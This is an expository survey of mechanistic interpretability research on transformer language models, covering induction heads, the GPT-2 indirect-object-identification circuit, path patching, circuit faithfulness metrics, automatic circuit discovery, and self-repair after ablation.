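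A high score says that two heads are linked, but not what the link does. To check that, Elhage and colleagues computed the eigenvalues of the matrices that take tokens to tokens through the heads. A positive eigenvalue means, roughly, that some group of tokens raises its own score, which is what matching and copying require. For every induction head, the eigenvalues were strongly positive both for the matching product and for the OV matrix. A large composition score does not imply this, so it counts as separate evidence for the proposed mechanism. (In the A B C A example, the product's three nonzero eigenvalues are all 1.)

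The score has been less useful in larger models. *Talking Heads* (2024) found that heads already known to interact did not reliably have higher scores than random heads. It cites Singh and colleagues for the same problem in larger models, but their model had only two layers of eight heads and a stream of 64 dimensions. The score recovered the strongest links in that small model but was much noisier than ablation, so model size can't fully explain the problem.

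Part of the problem is that the score combines all the directions a head uses. Suppose two heads each use 64 directions with equal strength, in a stream of 768 dimensions. If the directions are random, the score is about 0.036. If the heads share one direction exactly and the rest are random, it is 0.039. One shared direction may be enough to carry an important signal, but such a small increase is hard to detect among real heads, whose weights aren't random. *Talking Heads* therefore splits the matrices into separate directions before comparing them.

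Singh and colleagues got a clearer answer by removing first-layer heads and restoring, from a normal run, either the second layer's attention patterns or its values. With the three previous-token heads removed, accuracy was 99.85% when they restored the attention patterns and 69.87% when they restored the values. With the other five heads removed, accuracy was 34.27% when they restored the attention patterns and 99.32% when they restored the values. So the previous-token heads contributed mainly to where the second layer attended, and the other five mainly to what it copied. One previous-token head supported three induction heads, and the strongest induction head could work with any of the three previous-token heads.

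### Competition in the softmax

Reading a head's behaviour from its weights raises another problem, even in models with one attention layer. Elhage and colleagues described such models as collections of skip-trigrams, patterns like "keep … in mind" in which an earlier token and the current token together raise the score of a next token. They proposed treating the QK and OV matrices as tables from which these patterns can be read.

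The objection is that these tables leave out competition between tokens. The softmax makes attention add up to 1, so attention to one token reduces attention to the others. Suppose a head gives C an attention score of 0 and B an attention score of 5, and that attending to C raises the output score of T while attending to B has no effect on the output. If only C is present, the head predicts T. If B is also present, C gets less than 1% of the attention and the head barely raises T's score, but the table entry linking C to T is the same in both cases.

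Competition also lets a one-layer model do things that no sum of skip-trigrams can. In one example task, each text begins with A or B, continues with C or D, and then has Q. The next token is T after "A C" and "B D", and F after "A D" and "B C". Neither earlier token alone helps predict the answer, so adding up separate contributions from them cannot solve the task. Two heads can solve it. The first attends to B and writes nothing whenever B is present. Otherwise, it attends to C or D and writes the answer that is correct after A. The second does the same with A and B swapped.

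The authors replied that the tables describe preferences, and that skip-trigrams compete for attention. They compared the tables to a table of how strongly different proteins bind to a target, which is correct even though a strong binder can block a weak one. A footnote in the original paper does state that attention depends on all the available tokens, but one author later admitted not having realised that competition could produce behaviour like this.

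The remaining disagreement is about how much an explanation should depend on the texts a model usually processes. Critics argue that a token's score is meaningless unless we know which other tokens tend to occur alongside that token. The authors agree that this information helps, but worry more about explanations that hold on a narrow range of texts and fail on unusual ones.

The amount of attention a match gets can depend heavily on the surrounding text. In the A B C A example, a score of 1 gives B almost half of the attention, but the same score would give it less than 3% among a hundred positions where all the others score 0.

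### When induction heads form

Olsson and colleagues could not trace the weights through the MLPs in larger models, so to study those models they defined induction heads by behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head must attend to the token that followed the current token the last time it appeared (prefix matching), and it must raise the score of the token it attends to (copying). This test is quick to run on any head, but it doesn't identify the circuit behind the behaviour.

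"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 models through training and measured in-context learning as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this improved abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. The difference in loss between the two positions was below 0.15 before this window and about 0.4 after it. A difference of 0.4 means the model gave the correct token roughly 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. Induction heads formed in the same window. Neither change occurred in one-layer models.

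The models' errors changed as expected from the circuit. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models got better at completing the repeated name "Dursleys" and worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Two changes that happen together may have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues point out that models might learn at this stage to combine layers in general, which would make induction heads possible along with many other mechanisms. They therefore changed the architecture so that a head could mix the key at position $j$ with the key before it:

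$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\, k_{j-1}$$

Training sets $\alpha$ separately for each head, and $\sigma$ keeps the proportion between 0 and 1. In the A B C A example, this would put A into B's key without an earlier head. One-layer models with this change developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual. The experiment supports the proposed roles of the two heads, since supplying the previous-token head's contribution another way removed the need for a second layer.

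The researchers also removed heads one at a time from the trained small models. In models without MLPs, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. In small models with MLPs, removing induction heads also reduced in-context learning, but the researchers considered this only suggestive evidence that these heads were the main mechanism. They had no ablations for their full-scale models and relied instead on correlations, similarities to the small models and a few examples. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one head that passed the random-token test also attended to the appropriate words when translating between English, French and German.

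Removing one head at a time can also make a head seem less important than it is. In the small model that Singh and colleagues studied, removing the strongest induction head lowered accuracy by only about 1%, because the weaker heads together could do nearly the same work. Yet the model could reach 98% accuracy with the strongest head alone.

To find out why the heads appear so suddenly, the same team held parts of the circuit at their ideal behaviour throughout training and watched how the model learned the rest. The abrupt change seemed to come from three parts that depend on one another: copying the previous token forward, matching the current token to those copies, and copying the answer to the output. With the matching already in place, the model learned the copying smoothly. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025)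 found that batch size and context length predict when induction heads form, regardless of model size. They also found that formation depends strongly on how often and how reliably pairs of tokens repeat in the training data.

### Evidence from larger models

More recent ablations support the narrow claim that induction heads help larger models repeat sequences. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) gave models with 7 to 9 billion parameters a list of 500 words in random order, followed by a repeat of one word from the middle of the list. Several models gave the highest probability to the word that had followed the repeated word in the list. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5, that next word had a probability of 0.42% after the researchers removed the top induction head and 0.02% after they removed the top hundred. Removing a hundred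 other heads usually increased the tendency to continue the list. Llama 3.1 showed little of this tendency even before any heads were removed, so the result does not hold equally for every model.

Other modules also help continue repeated patterns. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found that removing the top induction head from small open models impaired copying, but removing the MLP in the same layer impaired it about as much or more. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) identified "context matching" heads, which help when the correct continuation depends on more than the last token. Without them, the induction heads attended to the right place less often. The two-head circuit is therefore better understood as a minimal version of what larger models use, although Barez and colleagues consider the basic principle the same.

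The broader claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning has less support. Whether it holds depends largely on what "in-context learning" means. Olsson and colleagues measured how much a model's predictions improve over the course of a text, whereas many researchers mean few-shot learning, in which a model performs a task after a few examples in its prompt. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs carry a compact representation of the task, in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. Few-shot accuracy depended mainly on the function-vector heads. When the researchers removed induction heads but kept the top function-vector heads, models with more than a billion parameters lost about as much accuracy as when they removed random heads.

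On the measure Olsson and colleagues used, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed with size. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that removing induction heads does more damage as the preceding text gets longer, while the damage from removing function-vector heads largely levels off. The two results are compatible if induction heads mostly help with repetition, since a longer text contains more to repeat.

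Yin and Steinhardt also observed that some function-vector heads behaved like induction heads earlier in training, and suggested that induction might help models learn the more abstract mechanism. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested whether models need to learn induction first. They trained a billion-parameter model but ignored its errors wherever copying from an earlier repeated pair would have given the right answer, which was about 32% of the tokens. Early in training, this model continued a repeated random sequence only 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model and 93.5% for one where they ignored the same number of positions at random.

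The abrupt change disappeared, and only one head out of 128 ever reached a prefix-matching score above 80%, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. The model still learned tasks whose answers do not appear in the prompt, such as naming the capital of Egypt after seeing the capitals of Greece and China. It averaged 19.5% over 34 tasks, against 20.6% for the ordinary model. When the researchers excluded the answer from the examples, it outperformed the ordinary model, 22.1% to 15.1%. At least at this scale, a model can learn such tasks without first developing many strong induction heads.

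Some prefix matching remained even so, perhaps because previous-token heads are useful for other things. Şahin and colleagues took the output of a layer with previous-token heads from a partly trained model and patched it into an untrained copy. The highest prefix-matching score among the untrained later heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. In the model trained without a reward for copying, the heads that still matched prefixes often lowered the score of the correct token, whereas induction heads raise it. Six of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores did this, compared with two of the top ten in the ordinary model. The attention patterns of those six heads alone would have suggested that they were helping to copy the token.

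## The circuit GPT-2 uses to pick a name

GPT-2 small continues the text "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced this choice to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. They called the task indirect object identification (IOI), because the right answer is the indirect object of the last clause and the wrong one is its subject. A simple rule for solving it is to list the names so far, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one left.

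The researchers generated test sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They measured performance by the logit difference, which is the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the other name, before the softmax turns scores into probabilities. Across 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56. A difference of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the other name. The model gave the correct name the higher score 99.3% of the time.

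### Path patching

The search began at the output and went backwards. At each stage the researchers chose a receiver, such as the output or the queries of some heads, and looked for the heads that affect it directly. Ordinary patching can't show this, because changing a head's output also changes every later head that reads it. Path patching removes those detours. It needs a second sentence from the same template with three unrelated names, such as "Alice and Tom went to the store. Peter gave a drink to", where no name repeats and so neither earlier name is the obvious answer. For each sending head, the researchers ran the model four times:

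1. They ran it on the original sentence and saved the output of every head.
2. They did the same for the three-name sentence.
3. They ran the original again with the sender's output from run 2 and every other head frozen at its output from run 1, and recorded what the receiver would now get.
4. They ran the original a last time, gave the receiver the recorded value, let everything after it proceed normally, and measured the logit difference.

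Freezing the other heads in run 3 blocks every route from the sender to the receiver that passes through another head. Routes through MLPs stay open because the model recomputes the MLPs. If the logit difference falls sharply in run 4, the receiver depended on the sender's output. The researchers averaged each measurement over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

### From the output back to the first "John"

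With the output as receiver, three heads stood out: 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the layer comes first, then the head, both counted from zero). At the final "to", these name mover heads give 59% of their attention to "Mary" on average. To find out what they copy, the researchers passed the stream at name tokens through each head's OV matrix and on to the output. The same name came out among the top five tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. So a name mover copies whichever name it attends to, and the choice between "Mary" and "John" must happen in its attention. (Two negative name movers lower the score of the name they attend to, and eight backup name movers take over when the main ones are missing. The next section deals with both.)

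Attention depends on queries and keys. Wang and colleagues focused on the name movers' queries because "Mary" comes early in the sentence, so its key probably contains little about the task. They looked for heads that affect these queries and found four, which they called S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject. At the final "to", these heads give about half their attention to the second "John". When the researchers patched all four, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

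The next receiver was the S-inhibition heads' values, which carry the information those heads read at the second "John". Two heads that affect these values are duplicate-token heads, which attend from the second "John" to the first. Two others attend from the second "John" to the token after the first "John", here "and". Both have the attention pattern of an induction head and passed the usual tests for one on repeated random tokens. They depend on two previous-token heads, as in the two-layer model of the last section.

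| Class | Heads | Attends from | Attends to | What the circuit uses it for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "and" | first "John" | lets the induction heads find "and" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | signals where the name occurred before |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9 | second "John" | "and" | signals the same |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | second "John" | steers the name movers away from "John" |
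| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | "Mary" | copies "Mary" to the output |

Three more heads with less regular attention patterns (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9) act on the S-inhibition heads' keys. With the ten negative and backup name movers, they bring the total to 26 heads.

The induction heads show how a correct explanation of a module can leave out its part in a circuit. Anyone who tested head 5.5 or 6.9 alone would conclude that it continues repeated patterns, which after the second "John" means predicting "and". In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads instead use the induction heads' output as a pointer to the first "John". Wang and colleagues did not work out how the induction heads produce this pointer.

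### What an S-inhibition head inhibits

An S-inhibition head is even harder to explain alone. It attends to the repeated name and writes something at the last position, which affects the output mainly through the name movers. In path patching, these heads were not among those with a large direct effect on the output. Someone studying such a head alone might naturally guess that it directly lowers the score of "John". *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an account of the circuit by GPT-5 that makes this guess, stating that these heads "actively suppress its logit at the final position".

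Let $x_t$ be the stream at the final "to" without the S-inhibition heads' contribution, $u$ that contribution, and $x_s$ the stream at an earlier position. Ignoring the rescaling before each read, a name mover's attention score for position $s$ is

$$(x_t + u)^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_s = x_t^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_s + u^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_s$$

where $W_{QK}$ belongs to the name mover. This is query composition. The last term has to be lower for "John" than for "Mary", and whether it is depends on the name mover's weights as much as on $u$.

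As an invented example, suppose all three name tokens start with a score of 0 and no other token gets any attention. The name mover then gives each a third of its attention and copies "John" with twice the strength of "Mary", because "John" occurs twice. If $u$ lowers the score of each "John" by 3, "Mary" gets 91% of the attention. The name mover's OV matrix has not changed, and the S-inhibition head has written neither name to the output.

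What $u$ contains was the subject of a further experiment. Wang and colleagues patched the S-inhibition heads' outputs from sentences in which they had changed the names, swapped the positions of the first two names, or both. They found two signals, one for which name to avoid and one for which position to avoid. The resulting logit difference was roughly

$$2.31\,P + 0.99\,T$$

Here $P$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one, and $T$ is 1 for the original name signal, 0 for a random name and −1 for the reversed one. The position signal matters more. With a random name but the right position, the logit difference was still 2.45. With both signals reversed it was −3.16, so the model preferred "John" about as strongly as it usually prefers "Mary". Adding text before the sentence barely changed the logit difference (3.57 against 3.56), which suggests that the position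 signal encodes the distance between the two occurrences of "John" rather than their place in the text.

The position signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Reversing it in their outputs lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as reversing it in the S-inhibition heads. Changing only the repeated name had less than 8% of that effect.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

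To test the whole explanation, the researchers ran the circuit with all other heads ablated, replacing each ablated head's output with its average over three-name sentences from the same template. This average keeps what is constant across those sentences, such as the fact that a name comes next, and removes the information about which name. Let $M$ be the full model, $C$ the circuit and $F$ the average logit difference, and write $C \setminus K$ for the circuit without the heads in $K$.

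*Faithfulness* requires $|F(M) - F(C)|$ to be small. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference.

*Completeness* requires $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ to be small for every set $K$ of heads in the circuit. Suppose a model contains two identical mechanisms, either of which is enough for the task. A circuit that includes only one of them is faithful but incomplete, because when that mechanism is removed from both the circuit and the model, only the model can still do the task. There are too many sets to test them all, so Wang and colleagues first tried random sets and whole classes of heads, for which the gaps were small. They then searched for the sets with the largest gaps and found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not say what was missing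 from the circuit.

*Minimality* requires that, for every head $v$ in the circuit, removing $v$ has a large effect once some set $K$ of other heads has been removed, so that $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large. This change was about a third of the original logit difference for induction head 5.5 and about 1% for two backup name movers, which the researchers accepted as large enough.

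Faithfulness is a weak test by itself. The researchers also built a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the negative and backup name movers. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, but testing it with random sets was enough to show that it was incomplete.

They also used the explanation to predict a failure. If the model picks the name that occurs only once, mentioning Mary a second time should cause more errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one about the gift, the model gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23.4% of the time, against 0.7% normally. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, this happened 0.4% of the time. Wang and colleagues concede that one could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

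The 26 heads don't do the task alone. Every test of these heads left the MLPs in place. When the researchers removed all the MLPs except the first layer's, the logit difference fell to −1.1.

### How the ablation affects the score

The 87% depends on several choices that the researchers could reasonably have made differently. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, varied them one at a time. Wang and colleagues had described connections between heads but tested the circuit by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated individual connections at the token positions the circuit specifies, which fits the original hypothesis best, the median score was well over 100%, meaning the circuit preferred the correct name more strongly than the full model did. Scores were lower when they replaced missing outputs with values from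 a single three-name sentence instead of an average, and when they ignored token positions.

The circuit's score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after computing percentages. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 for both, so the circuit scores 100%. Computing the percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and the other order would have produced a substantially higher score. The circuit's scores on individual sentences varied widely, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, so part of the good average comes from errors that cancel.

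A stricter method called causal scrubbing produced results that differed from the 87%, and Variengien, who helped find the circuit, gave similar reasons for the difference. Causal scrubbing replaces missing values with ones from other inputs, which is more destructive here than averaging. It also restricts the paths by which information can reach each head, whereas the original test let any head in the circuit read from any other.

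Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task, and they don't conclude that one kind is correct. If missing outputs are set to zero, the circuit has to include whatever provides the information that a name comes next. If they are replaced with averages from similar sentences, the averages already contain that information, and the circuit only has to choose the name. They showed the same effect in a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, where one connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Setting that connection to zero breaks the program, but patching it from another input changes nothing. Three automatic search methods had seemed to miss part of the true circuit because they used patching, while the reference circuit assumed zeros. When the reference circuit was also based on patching, all three recovered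 it perfectly.

### Statistical tests of six circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) replaced scores with tests that a circuit can pass or fail. A circuit passes the *equivalence* test if it and the full model each outscore the other on about half of the inputs. It passes the *independence* test if the scores of the model without the circuit are statistically unrelated to those of the full model. It passes the *minimality* test if removing any of its connections has a larger effect than removing one from a random path that was added to the circuit and presumably does nothing.

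They tested four circuits that people had found in trained transformers and two that they knew exactly because a program had been compiled into the weights. One of the four completes year ranges such as "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year, and another fills in argument names in the documentation of Python functions.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
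| Two compiled programs | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| Name picking (IOI) | fail | fail | fail |
| Later year | fail | fail | fail |

The IOI circuit's three failures are not equally serious. The equivalence test measures how often the circuit scores higher than the model, but not by how much. A circuit that always picked the right name would fail if its logit difference were always 13% below the model's, while a circuit with large errors in both directions could pass. Failing the independence test is more informative because it means the rest of the model still contains relevant information, as the search for incomplete sets had suggested. On minimality, Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the circuit's connections with little effect on its faithfulness.

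The researchers also ran easier tests, and the IOI circuit did well on them. It was significantly more faithful than random circuits that contained 90% of the model's connections. Removing it did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. With one kind of ablation, it even did more damage than removing everything, so the researchers warn against judging a circuit by removal alone. They conclude that the published circuits fall short of the ideal but are far from random.

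### The model's mistakes

GPT-2 small picks the wrong name in about 0.9% of sentences, too few to affect an average score much. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, scored those sentences separately. When they replaced the outputs of modules outside the published circuit with averages, the circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the sentences the model got right, but reproduced only 15.2% of its errors. Because there were only two names to choose from, the circuit picked the correct one in the other 84.8%. Three circuits found by automatic methods reproduced between 11.4% and 41.7% of the errors.

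A circuit can therefore explain how a model might do a task without explaining what this model does when it fails. Zhang and colleagues traced much of this omission to heads that the circuit had left out. They searched for these heads and added 63, each at a specific token position. On 26,000 new sentences, the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Adding random heads in the same pattern raised the share much less, to a median of 29.3% and a maximum of 41.3%.

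Most of the recovered errors arise because the added heads change what the S-inhibition heads pass to the name movers. Patching only this change into the name movers' queries, leaving the rest of the original circuit unchanged, reproduced 120 of the 137 recovered errors. Some of the added heads' influence came from the object in the sentence. When the researchers replaced the information these heads read at the object, for example using "snack" in place of "bone", the correct name returned in 107 cases. They could not tell which property of the object mattered.

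The name movers' keys, which Wang and colleagues had set aside, also contributed to the errors. Five heads in the first layer alter the stream at the correct name, and restoring only the resulting keys reproduced 35 of the errors.

### Automatic discovery

Finding this circuit by hand took many rounds of patching and inspection. ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, automates the backward search. It starts at the output and patches one connection at a time with its value from another input. If the model's output changes by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC deletes the connection. The connections that remain at the end form the circuit.

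Testing every connection is slow in a large model, so attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. For a connection from module $i$ to module $j$, the estimate is

$$\text{effect}_{i \to j} \approx \big(a_i^{\text{new}} - a_i\big)^{\top}\, \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_j}$$

where $a_i$ is the sender's output on the original input, $a_i^{\text{new}}$ its output on the other input, $x_j$ the receiver's input and $m$ the logit difference. Two forward runs and one backward pass give every term. The estimate is poor where the gradient at one point misrepresents a larger change, as in a head that already gives nearly all its attention to one position. A variant called EAP-IG therefore averages the gradient over several steps. Another family of methods trains a mask that switches off as many connections as possible while keeping the output the same.

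Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark to compare such methods. For four ordinary language models nobody knows the true circuits, so the benchmark measures how closely the discovered ones match the model's behaviour. If $f(C_k)$ is the faithfulness of a circuit containing a share $k$ of the connections, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a model with everything ablated, the distance is

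$$\int_0^1 \big|1 - f(C_k)\big|\, dk$$

They approximated it with ten circuit sizes, so that no method gains from a lucky choice of size. They also trained a fifth model to perform the IOI task with a circuit they had specified. Because they knew the true connections in this model, they could check directly whether a method ranks them above the others. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

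| Method | GPT-2 small, distance (0 is best) | Qwen2.5 0.5B, distance (0 is best) | Known circuit, ranking (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Patching each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, steps between inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, steps between activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Trained mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.74 |

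All five methods found circuits in GPT-2 small that behave very much like the model, but their results differed on the known circuit. The method that measures each effect exactly had come first on GPT-2 small, yet it ranked the known circuit's true connections worse than chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they gave this slow method too few examples, and that the effects of removing connections one by one may not predict the effect of removing many together. One trained model is a narrow basis for a general conclusion, but the result shows that a method can do well at matching a model's behaviour and still do badly at finding the right connections.

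In a competition based on the benchmark, the approaches that did particularly well combined several methods or filtered out components with unstable effects (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025).

These methods list connections but don't explain what any of them is for. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that explaining a circuit still largely requires people, and introduces a benchmark for AI agents that attempt it. The IOI circuit is a poor test for such agents because they may have read about it. GPT-5's account of the circuit lists specific heads but wrongly credits Anthropic with the discovery, which Wang and colleagues made at Redwood Research and the University of California, Berkeley.

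### Several circuits for one behaviour

People who refer to "the" IOI circuit assume that there is only one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this assumption on networks small enough to examine exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They tried every possible part of the network as a circuit and found 85 that always gave the right answer.

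They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. A network can compute XOR in different ways, such as "either input, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". An interpretation counted as valid if the gates matched the neurons' activations at every step. Each circuit had about 536 valid interpretations on average, and there were more than 45,000 in total.

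Starting from the algorithm did not help. The researchers took two ways of computing XOR and looked for neurons that carry each intermediate value. They then replaced those neurons' activations with activations from another input and compared the output with the algorithm's prediction. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, with a total of 159 different ways to match intermediate values to neurons. When the researchers enlarged each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of valid circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000.

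One can object that such networks are very different from language models, which have to share their parts among many tasks. The study offers some support for this objection, since networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer valid explanations, at least up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show why. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

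Another response is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets researchers predict and change the model's behavior. Méloux and colleagues consider this reasonable, provided researchers state which of the two they need. It works less well for untested inputs, where two explanations that have given the same predictions so far may give different ones.

Evidence from actual language models suggests that some of the variety is harmless. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Every circuit was for continuing a repeated sequence, but the tokens ranged from rare to common. The circuits for rare and common tokens contained different connections, and so did circuits from repeated extractions with tokens of the same frequency. Yet connections found only with rare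 tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

Their explanation is that the model has redundant routes, so ACDC can delete any one of them but not all, and small differences in the input determine which one remains. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow two rules with different components, and the tests distinguished them. So two circuits with different connections may implement the same mechanism. This doesn't resolve the XOR result, where the competing explanations describe different algorithms.

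It is also unclear how far GPT-2 small relies on a single mechanism for the IOI task. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) measured the importance of the model's components exactly, rather than approximating it with gradients, and still found that it varied from one IOI sentence to the next. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) introduces CEAP, a method whose circuits change less than EAP-IG's, or by the same amount, when researchers draw new sentences from the same source. But it reports that the model uses distinct circuits for different sentence templates, and recommends searching for each circuit separately.

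*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested how well circuits transfer between sentence forms. In one comparison, a circuit found on sentences like "Mary and John … John" scored 0.87 on that form but 0.54 on "John and Mary … John". A circuit found on the second form scored 0.94 on that form and 0.93 on the first. Whether a circuit generalises can therefore depend on the sentences used to find it, and a circuit averaged over 15 templates may combine several different circuits.

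### Reuse in other tasks

If a head's role depends on the heads it connects to, the same group of connected heads might do the same job in other tasks. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compared IOI with Colored Objects, a task in which the model must name the colour of one of several objects. The two tasks shared about 78% of their most important attention heads.

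Shared heads are not strong evidence of a shared mechanism, since the two induction heads in the IOI circuit already do something different from their usual job. The same study has better evidence from an experiment in which the researchers used an explanation from one task to predict the effect of an intervention in another. Some parts of the IOI circuit were inactive on the colour task. When the researchers made them behave more as they do in IOI, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. The later heads also changed as expected from the IOI circuit, with the inhibition heads redirecting the mover heads.

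## Modules that take over when another is removed

GPT-2 small's circuit for picking a name includes three name mover heads, which copy the right name to the output. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three together, the logit difference between the right and wrong names fell by only 5%. They repeated the path patching with these heads ablated, found other heads that now affected the output directly, and called the eight strongest "backup name movers".

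In the intact model these eight heads don't form an obvious group. Four behave much like name movers. Of the other four, two attend equally to "Mary" and "John" and copy both, one mainly copies the first "John", and one seems to track the subjects of clauses and copies the second "John". Explaining each head in isolation would not reveal that together they can replace the name movers. Judging the name movers by the effect of removing them would wrongly suggest that the name movers hardly matter.

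### Either module, or both

Suppose modules A and B feed module C, and only C connects to the output. The model scores 100% when C is active and 0% when it isn't.

If either module A or module B is enough to activate C (an OR relation), removing just one of them has no effect, but removing both stops C from activating. The separate effects add up to 0%, although the two modules together account for all of C's activation. If C needs both modules (an AND relation), removing either one stops C from activating. The two effects then add up to 200%, so neither can be read as a module's share of the result.

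Patching can run in two directions, and Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) show in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that each reveals only one of these relations. A corrupting patch tests whether a module is necessary by putting its activation from an altered input into a run on the original input. A restoring patch tests whether the module is sufficient by putting its activation from the original input into a run on the altered one.

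| Experiment | Score if either is enough | Score if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Original input, no patch | 100% | 100% |
| Corrupt A only | 100% | 0% |
| Corrupt A and B | 0% | 0% |
| Altered input, no patch | 0% | 0% |
| Restore A only | 100% | 0% |
| Restore A and B | 100% | 100% |

Corrupting one module at a time finds modules A and B when both are needed but misses them when either is enough. Restoring one at a time does the reverse. Ablation and most automatic circuit searches work like corrupting patches, so they tend to miss modules that can replace each other.

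Restoring a module's original activation during a run on altered input can also hide the role of earlier modules. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A previous-token head carries "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", because the neuron's original activation already includes the head's contribution. Restoring the head alone has no effect if "Peace" is still missing from the altered input.

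### Measuring self-repair

Self-repair is a change in later modules that offsets the ablation of an earlier one. To measure it, researchers compare two effects. A module's direct effect is what its output adds to a token's score through the residual stream alone, with the outputs of all other modules held fixed. Its total effect is the change in the score when researchers ablate the module and let everything after it respond. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define

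$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's score and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated module's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the score directly, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues made this comparison for whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output at the last token with that layer's output on each of 15 other prompts, and measured how the direct effect of every later layer changed.

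The total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since an ablation can also disrupt later layers. In the examples they show, a later attention layer contributed much more to the correct answer after the ablation than before. They called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads. Late MLP layers compensated by lowering the score of the most likely token less than they did in the intact model.

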